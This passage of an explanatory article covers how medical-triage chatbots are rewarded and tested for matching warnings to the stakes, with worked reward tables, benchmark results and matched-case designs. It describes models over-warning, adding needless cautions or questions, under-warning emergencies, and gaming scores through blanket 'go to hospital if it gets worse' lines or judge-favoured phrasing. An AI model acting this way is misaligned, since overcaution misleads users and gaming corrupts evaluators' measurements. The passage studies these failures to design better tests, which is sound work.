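Relabelling is also harder when the output is prose, because changing the level means rewriting the advice. The model could instead estimate the probability of each urgency level before it answers. Separate software could then apply the threshold to choose a level, and the model could write an answer for that level. Someone would still have to check that the wording matched the chosen level.

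### A worked example of a two-sided reward

The following reward is an illustration that combines these ideas, and its numbers are choices made for the example. It takes the product from safe-completion training and the penalties from the FIRM score, with a miss three times as bad as a false alarm. Clinicians assign each training case an urgency level. A judge then reads the chatbot's answer, records the level a user would take from it, and looks up the penalty:

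reward = h × (1 − penalty / 2.25)

Here h is the quality of the rest of the answer, from 0 to 1, and 2.25 is the largest possible penalty, for telling someone with an emergency to stay at home. If h is 1 for every answer, the rewards for three cases are:

| Advice in the answer | "Mentions a doctor", any case | Sore throat (deserves A) | New chest pain on exertion (deserves C) | Worsening asthma (deserves D) |
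|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| B: doctor within weeks | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| D: emergency department now | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The second column shows a one-sided criterion that gives a point to any answer that mentions a doctor or a hospital. It gives the same point for telling the asthma patient to see a doctor in a few weeks as for sending them to hospital now, and it penalises the correct answer about the sore throat.

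The difference grows over many users. Suppose 70% of cases resemble the sore throat, 25% the chest pain and 5% the asthma. A chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor within 48 hours averages 1.00 on the one-sided criterion, while one that gives perfect advice averages 0.30. With the two-sided reward, the first chatbot averages 0.83 and the second 1.00.

Multiplying by h stops the model from compensating for bad triage with extra detail. For example, a rubric for the asthma case might have ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is correct triage. Under a simple sum, a long answer that says "within 48 hours" but meets the other nine criteria scores 0.9, while a shorter one that says "go now" and meets seven of the other nine scores 0.8. If h is the share of the other nine criteria met, the two-sided reward gives the long answer 0.67 and the shorter one 0.78.

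### How such a reward could go wrong

The first obstacle is that the model may never try a different level of urgency. Most of these experiments used a kind of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The psychiatric chatbots usually gave the same level when asked again. If every sampled answer contains the same referral, they all receive the same penalty and the model learns nothing about urgency. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar problem. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single dimension, all the answers in about two-thirds of groups received the same reward.

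Example answers with the right levels of urgency would give the model some variety to start from. Mu et al. and Yuan et al. both trained models on examples of the intended behaviour before reinforcement learning.

The labels for the middle levels, B and C, are another weakness because clinicians agree least about them. Suppose three of five clinicians label a case B and two label it C. If the reward is averaged over their labels, the expected penalty is 0.30 for answering B and 0.15 for answering C, so the reward favors C even though most of the clinicians chose B. In general, the reward favors moving up a level whenever more than a quarter of the clinicians support the higher level.

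That may be sensible if the clinicians disagree because of real doubt about the patient, but if they disagree because their habits differ, the reward trains the model to over-warn. A developer could use the majority's label instead, but would lose the information that the case was borderline.

The model could also learn an alarming style through h, the judge's score for the rest of the answer. For the vague chest discomfort in the section on theory, C was the best level. With the two-sided reward, C has an expected reward of 0.83 × h and D has 0.79 × h. If the judge rates the rest of the answer just 6% higher when the tone is more alarming, the model gets a higher expected reward for choosing D and sending the person to hospital. A slight preference for a calm tone would push the model towards B in the same way. Developers could reduce this risk by hiding the triage advice from the judge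 who scores h, though the tone of the remaining text might still reveal it.

Safe-completion training can introduce a preference for general cautions. Yuan and colleagues measured helpfulness on a scale that gives a bare refusal 1 point out of 4, and gives 2 to an answer that doesn't do the task but offers safety education. If the training judge scored answers similarly, it would reward adding general cautions to a refusal. They did not report whether cautions also became more common in answers to harmless questions.

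Finally, the training may not carry over to new kinds of danger. The confidence training by Damani and colleagues helped on unfamiliar questions, but the calibration error was still seven times as large as on familiar ones. In a version trained on mathematics, starting with example explanations of uncertainty, which give a model some variety to learn from, led to the best calibration but made the model markedly less accurate on other subjects.

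Deka's results show a similar pattern. One small model scored 70.2 on tasks it had been trained on, compared with 65.7 for the much larger general model Gemma-4-31B, on an accuracy scale where guessing scores zero. On unfamiliar tasks, the small model scored 31.0 and Gemma scored 52.6. Both models did worse on the unfamiliar tasks, but the small model's score fell about three times as much.

A chatbot trained only on medical triage could learn that worsening asthma needs immediate care without learning to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is. The obvious remedy is to add legal and financial cases to the training data, but experts in those fields may not agree on how urgent each case is.

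## How to test whether warnings are graded

A chatbot can agree almost perfectly with doctors overall and still miss emergencies. In July 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. The questions were split evenly between low, moderate and high risk. A panel of clinicians had already placed each one on a five-level scale, from calling emergency services to monitoring at home. Two respiratory physicians then judged which level each answer recommended, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

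| Chatbot | Weighted kappa | Under-warned, of 150 | Over-warned, of 150 | High-risk questions under-warned, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.89 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.84 | 20 | 11 | 11 |

All three chatbots had a weighted kappa above 0.8, which researchers often treat as almost perfect agreement. But Grok 4.1 gave too low a level for 11 of the 50 questions that called for emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 was counted as making the same error on four, but that count may be too low. Its advice was acceptable for only 42 of the 50 high-risk questions, and the published categories explain at most six of the other eight.

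### How kappa hides missed emergencies

Weighted kappa compares a chatbot's disagreement with the correct levels to the disagreement that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed / average disagreement expected by chance)

In the widely used quadratic version, the disagreement for each answer is the square of the number of levels it is off by. The disagreement expected by chance comes from shuffling the chatbot's answers among the cases.

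Suppose a test has ten cases at each of the four levels from A to D. A chatbot answers every case correctly except the ten emergencies at level D, for which it answers C, "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Its average disagreement is 10/40, or 0.25. Shuffling its answers would give an average of 2.0, so its kappa is 1 − 0.25/2.0, or 0.88. That counts as almost perfect agreement, even though the chatbot never sends anyone to hospital.

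The score is high because the cases cover the whole scale, so random answers would often be wrong by two or three levels. Missing every emergency by one level is a small error by comparison. Kappa also penalises a missed emergency no more than a false alarm of the same size.

### The same answers under different measures

The next table shows how five invented chatbots score on those 40 cases. The last column is the average FIRM penalty, which counts a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm and weights the boundaries equally.

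| Chatbot | Exact accuracy | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation (τ_b) | Over-warned | Under-warned | Emergencies missed | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers C for four emergencies | 90% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0% | 10% | 4 of 10 | 0.08 |
| Answers D for four cases at C | 90% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 10% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Never answers D | 75% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0% | 25% | 10 of 10 | 0.19 |
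| One level too high | 25% | 0.70 | 0.91 | 75% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0.19 |
| Always answers D | 25% | 0.00 | Undefined | 75% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0.38 |

Accuracy, kappa and rank correlation don't distinguish the first two chatbots, although one misses four emergencies and the other misses none. The error rates and the penalty do, but the error rates are identical for the last two chatbots, which behave very differently. The chatbot that always answers D gives users no information about urgency, but the one that is always a level too high still distinguishes most of the cases, so relabelling could largely correct it.

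The penalty also gives the same score to the chatbot that misses every emergency and the one that is a level too high, because ten misses add as much to the penalty as 30 false alarms. Tripling the weight on the boundary below D would raise the penalty to 0.56 for the first chatbot and 0.31 for the second. It is safest to publish the number of answers at each level for each correct level, so that readers can apply their own weights.

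Real models also produce similarly misleading scores. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) maps 914 health cases from five sources onto the four-level scale. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made almost no mistakes on level C cases, largely because they also answered C for many cases that belonged at other levels.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested models on 200 synthetic fever cases based on visits to Nigerian clinics. For each case, the model chose whether to treat the patient at the clinic, refer them today or refer them now. An earlier version of the safety score counted either kind of referral as a success in an emergency, so Llama 3.1 8B scored 100% even though it chose "refer today" for 77 of the 100 emergencies.

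Gabriel and Olawuyi also scored the models under three sets of penalties. When the penalty for needless referrals was low, answering "refer now" for everyone beat all three language models. When it was high, Llama 3.1 8B came first, barely ahead of answering "refer today" for everyone. Half the cases were emergencies, which favours referring everyone. A test should therefore use a realistic mix of cases and compare models with policies that always give the same answer.

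### Emergency referrals in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, can penalise needless emergency referrals, but probably not by much. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones an answer meets. Each criterion can add or subtract points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), so an answer with a needless referral might lose points on one criterion but gain them on several others.

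One of HealthBench's themes is emergency referrals. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 453 of its conversations in which most physicians had agreed on a single category. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were non-emergencies and 180 were conditional cases, where the need for emergency care depended on a missing fact. It is therefore right to mention emergency care in some way in 70% of them.

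Very few of these conversations involve minor complaints. Linzmayer and colleagues placed them on the four-level scale, and of the 250 with one clear level, 188 were at D and only ten were at A, the least urgent. They also criticise HealthBench's urgency labels as coarse. "Stay at home" and "see a doctor tomorrow" both count as non-emergency advice, so the category alone can't show that someone with a sore throat got the wrong advice.

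You et al. asked five models to choose the category. No model sent more than six of the 134 non-emergencies for immediate care, but the models classed 28% to 49% of the non-emergencies as conditional. Most of the over-warnings were therefore of the form "go to hospital if". This was a classification task that did not use HealthBench's own scoring, so it doesn't show how many points such a warning would lose.

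### Urgent language counted as risk

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a measure that looks only at the wording of an answer. The Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score adds up weights for phrases that could do harm if they were unsupported, including instructions to stop a drug and advice to go to the emergency room:

score = sum of the weights of the phrases found / (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

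Suppose "go to the emergency room" has a weight of 1. A 15-token answer that gives this advice to someone whose throat is closing scores 0.27 (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Burying the same advice in a 200-token answer would lower the score to 0.16. Telling that person "This usually settles by itself, so try to rest" would be dangerous, but the answer scores 0 if none of its words are on the list of weighted terms.

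Doshi presents the score as a signal of potential harm for comparing models, and states that it doesn't measure whether advice is correct. The score gives more weight to explicit advice against seeking care than to urgent language, which helps when the bad advice is explicit. But it can't test whether warnings are graded, because it doesn't compare the urgency of the answer with the urgency of the case.

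Doshi's 200 test prompts include one from someone who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours. The largest of three small, older models used urgent language in 33.5% of its answers, and the smallest in 0.5%. Doshi counts this language towards a model's risk, although some of the warnings were probably needed. A second measure, of how closely an answer relates to the question, doesn't identify unneeded warnings, because "Go to the emergency room for your sore throat" is closely related to a question about a sore throat.

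### Matched cases

The most direct test of whether warnings are graded is to change only the stakes. In these invented messages, the location of the swelling changes between rows, and the tone changes between the two columns.

| Correct level | Calm message | Frightened message |
|---|---|---|
| A | "A bee stung my ankle ten minutes ago and my ankle has swollen up. What should I do?" | "I'm terrified. A bee stung my ankle ten minutes ago and my ankle has swollen up. Am I going to die?" |
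| D | "A bee stung my ankle ten minutes ago and my lips have swollen up. What should I do?" | "I'm terrified. A bee stung my ankle ten minutes ago and my lips have swollen up. Am I going to die?" |

Swelling around a sting is normal, while swelling of the lips after a sting on the ankle suggests a dangerous allergic reaction. A test can present each symptom in both a calm message and a frightened one. A well-graded chatbot responds more urgently to the swollen lips than to the swollen ankle, whatever the tone of the message. The calm message about the lips describes an emergency, even though the frightened message about the ankle sounds more alarming.

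The test should award a point only when the chatbot gets both messages in a pair right. A chatbot that always answers D would get about half of the messages right but no points for the pairs that differ in stakes.

*BayesBench* (2026) offers a way to build such pairs on a larger scale. It labels each detail of a case as alarming, neutral or reassuring, based on which way that detail alone would push a triage clinician. A test designer could replace an alarming detail with a neutral one of similar length. Other pairs should change something that doesn't affect the urgency. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) used the same description of a persistent headache with blurred vision while varying the patient's circumstances. It also sampled each prompt repeatedly, which matters because a single changed answer could be chance.

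A tester can also keep the patient the same and change the stated consequences of a mistake. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using the cases from the ChatGPT Health study. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. In the main analysis, the models gave an emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time, though the emergencies covered only two conditions.

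The team then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral. Capable models generally shifted their recommendations in the right direction, though Claude models shifted less than the instructions implied and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning shifted very little. This is more encouraging than the earlier experiment, in which models ignored the penalty for a wrong answer. Asking for the probability separately also helps show whether a model ranked the cases wrongly or used the wrong threshold.

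### AI judges of free text

A test should score ordinary written answers, because those are what people read. Linzmayer and colleagues had 12 models answer 527 clear cases both by choosing a letter and in prose. Every model over-warned less and under-warned more in prose. Claude Opus 4.7 under-warned in 7% of cases when choosing letters and 26% when writing prose. Answers to emergencies often opened with softer advice, such as contacting a doctor, and later gave the reasons to go to hospital.

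Researchers then usually have an AI judge decide which level the prose conveys. In AcuityBench, GPT-4.1 chose the same level as one human reader 75% of the time and another 84% of the time, while the two readers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), two reviewers checked GPT-5.5's labels for 120 answers. One agreed with 95% of the labels and the other with 85%. On whether an answer recommended urgent care, they agreed with 99% and 95%. With clear instructions, AI judges seem to read answers about as reliably as people do.

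But an AI judge may grade some chatbots' answers more accurately than others'. In the audit by Reis and colleagues, the weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the doctors was 0.71 for DeepSeek V3's answers but only 0.42 for Grok 3's. The two doctors agreed with each other about equally well on both chatbots, with 0.76 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.71 for Grok 3. Differences between chatbots in such an audit may therefore partly reflect how well the judge grades each one. GPT-4o also graded its own answers, and the team had chosen it from five candidates using the same sample that measured its reliability, which slightly inflates the agreement figures.

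Researchers should check the judge on each chatbot separately, using answers that weren't used to choose the judge. They should pay most attention to the boundary between C and D, where a mistake by the judge can hide a missed emergency.

A test's answer key can be less reliable than its judge. In the audit by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the physician reviewed 15 contested answers for what they literally recommended. The physician agreed with at least one of the two AI judges every time, and disagreed mostly with the answer key.

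### Conditional advice and its readers

Researchers score conditional advice by incompatible rules, each of which reduces advice with several branches to a single level. Reis and colleagues recorded the strongest referral anywhere in an answer. The respiratory benchmark counted only advice tied to symptoms in the question. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, treats "if it doesn't get better, then go" as no referral when the patient needs to be seen in person.

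A better method is to record every branch and work out where it would send patients whose full details the tester knows. Suppose many people write only "A bee stung me and I've swollen up." For one in 20 the swelling is on the lips, which deserves D, and for the rest it is around the sting, which deserves A. With the same costs as before, and if readers follow the branch that applies to them, the average penalties are:

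| Advice | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.11 |
| Go to the emergency department now | 0.71 |
| Go now if your lips, tongue or throat are swollen, otherwise stay at home | 0.00 |
| Go now if you pass out, otherwise stay at home | 0.11 |

The third answer beats any single level. The fourth scores no better than "stay at home", because its condition comes too late.

If one in five readers with swollen lips overlooked the condition in the third answer, its penalty would rise to 0.02. Only testing with readers can show how often that happens. Linzmayer and colleagues checked whether people applying their rubric agreed with the AI judge, but that check doesn't show what a worried patient would understand. A test could give each volunteer one case and one randomly chosen answer, sometimes with the warning removed, then ask what they would do and how soon.

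### Several turns

A chatbot may need to ask a question before it can choose a level of urgency. CARE-Bench tests this by revealing 500 cases in up to three stages. At each stage, the correct action is either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. One example begins "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care advice and a long list of reasons to call 911, and asked its questions only at the end. Emergency care would be right if the person then mentioned weakness on one side, but self-care might be enough if they had only skipped a meal and quickly recovered.

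Hua and colleagues tested 11 models with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. The models asked for more information only 33.5% of the time when that was the correct action. In the public part of the test, they chose the right action 73.9% of the time at the last stage, when they had all the information, but 58.4% of the time across all stages. They got every stage of a case right only 34.9% of the time. A test that supplies all the information at once would not detect the mistakes models make at earlier stages.

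A model may also ask for more information when it doesn't need it. You et al. asked a model called Jev, which outputs probabilities for a fixed set of choices, whether it had enough information at each of 135 stages. It correctly identified 36 of the 37 stages where it needed more, but also asked for more at 54 of the other 98. Tests should therefore deduct points for needless questions, especially in an emergency.

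In CARE-Bench, the models never see their own earlier replies and the patient's next message doesn't depend on them, so it doesn't test a full conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can ask questions without a second model playing the patient. Such a test should include cases where a later detail changes the urgency, because *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on the patient's first complaint.

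### Correct levels when experts disagree

Matched pairs and careful judges help only if the correct level is known, and experts often disagree about it. For AcuityBench, five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases, and their ratings of 217 cases were too divided to support one answer. The share was higher for posts from a medical forum on Reddit, at 133 of 362. Clinicians in the psychiatric study also disagreed, most of all about the middle levels.

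Leaving out the disputed cases would make the results cleaner but the task easier. Testers could instead accept any level that a substantial share of the clinicians chose, and report those cases separately. They should also recruit more than one kind of clinician, since emergency physicians and family doctors may draw the line between C and D in different places. *KinyaMed* (2026), which describes a system that assigns urgency to patients' written messages, reports finding no validated scale for that task in any language. The established scales rely on an examination or a conversation.

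Patient outcomes are a good standard for checking the calibration of a model's probabilities, but they can't simply replace the clinicians' levels. Chest pain that turns out to be indigestion still deserved an urgent warning if nobody could have known that at the time.

Law and finance lack an agreed scale of urgency, so testers could start from deadlines, such as the last day to contest an eviction or the hours in which a bank can still stop a transfer. They could also ask experts which of two cases is more urgent, then check whether the model ranks them the same way. This would work even where experts can't agree on a level of urgency for each case.

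### How a developer could game the test

A model can earn points by adding "go to hospital if it gets worse" to every answer if the test credits the strongest advice anywhere in an answer, or by always asking a question if the test credits questions. Matched pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes cases reveal both habits, provided that an unnecessary warning or question in the low-stakes case loses points.

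*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a flag for critical safety errors that good scores elsewhere can't cancel. If only missed emergencies trigger such a flag, it can make warnings less graded, because a model can avoid the flag by always sending people to hospital. The test therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

Developers can also train on the test. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training models on the HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on, which include emergency referral. This may improve the models, but a high score on the same criteria is then weak evidence that they match warnings to the stakes elsewhere. Hua and colleagues limit this problem by keeping about half of their final test cases out of the public release. A private test should also use a different AI judge from the one used in training, because a model can learn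 which phrases a particular judge rates as urgent.

Testers can also game the test by choosing the penalty ratio or the mix of cases after seeing the results. In IyawoBench, a different system came first under each of the three sets of penalties. Testers should publish their penalties before they collect answers, and report how the ranking changes under other reasonable choices.
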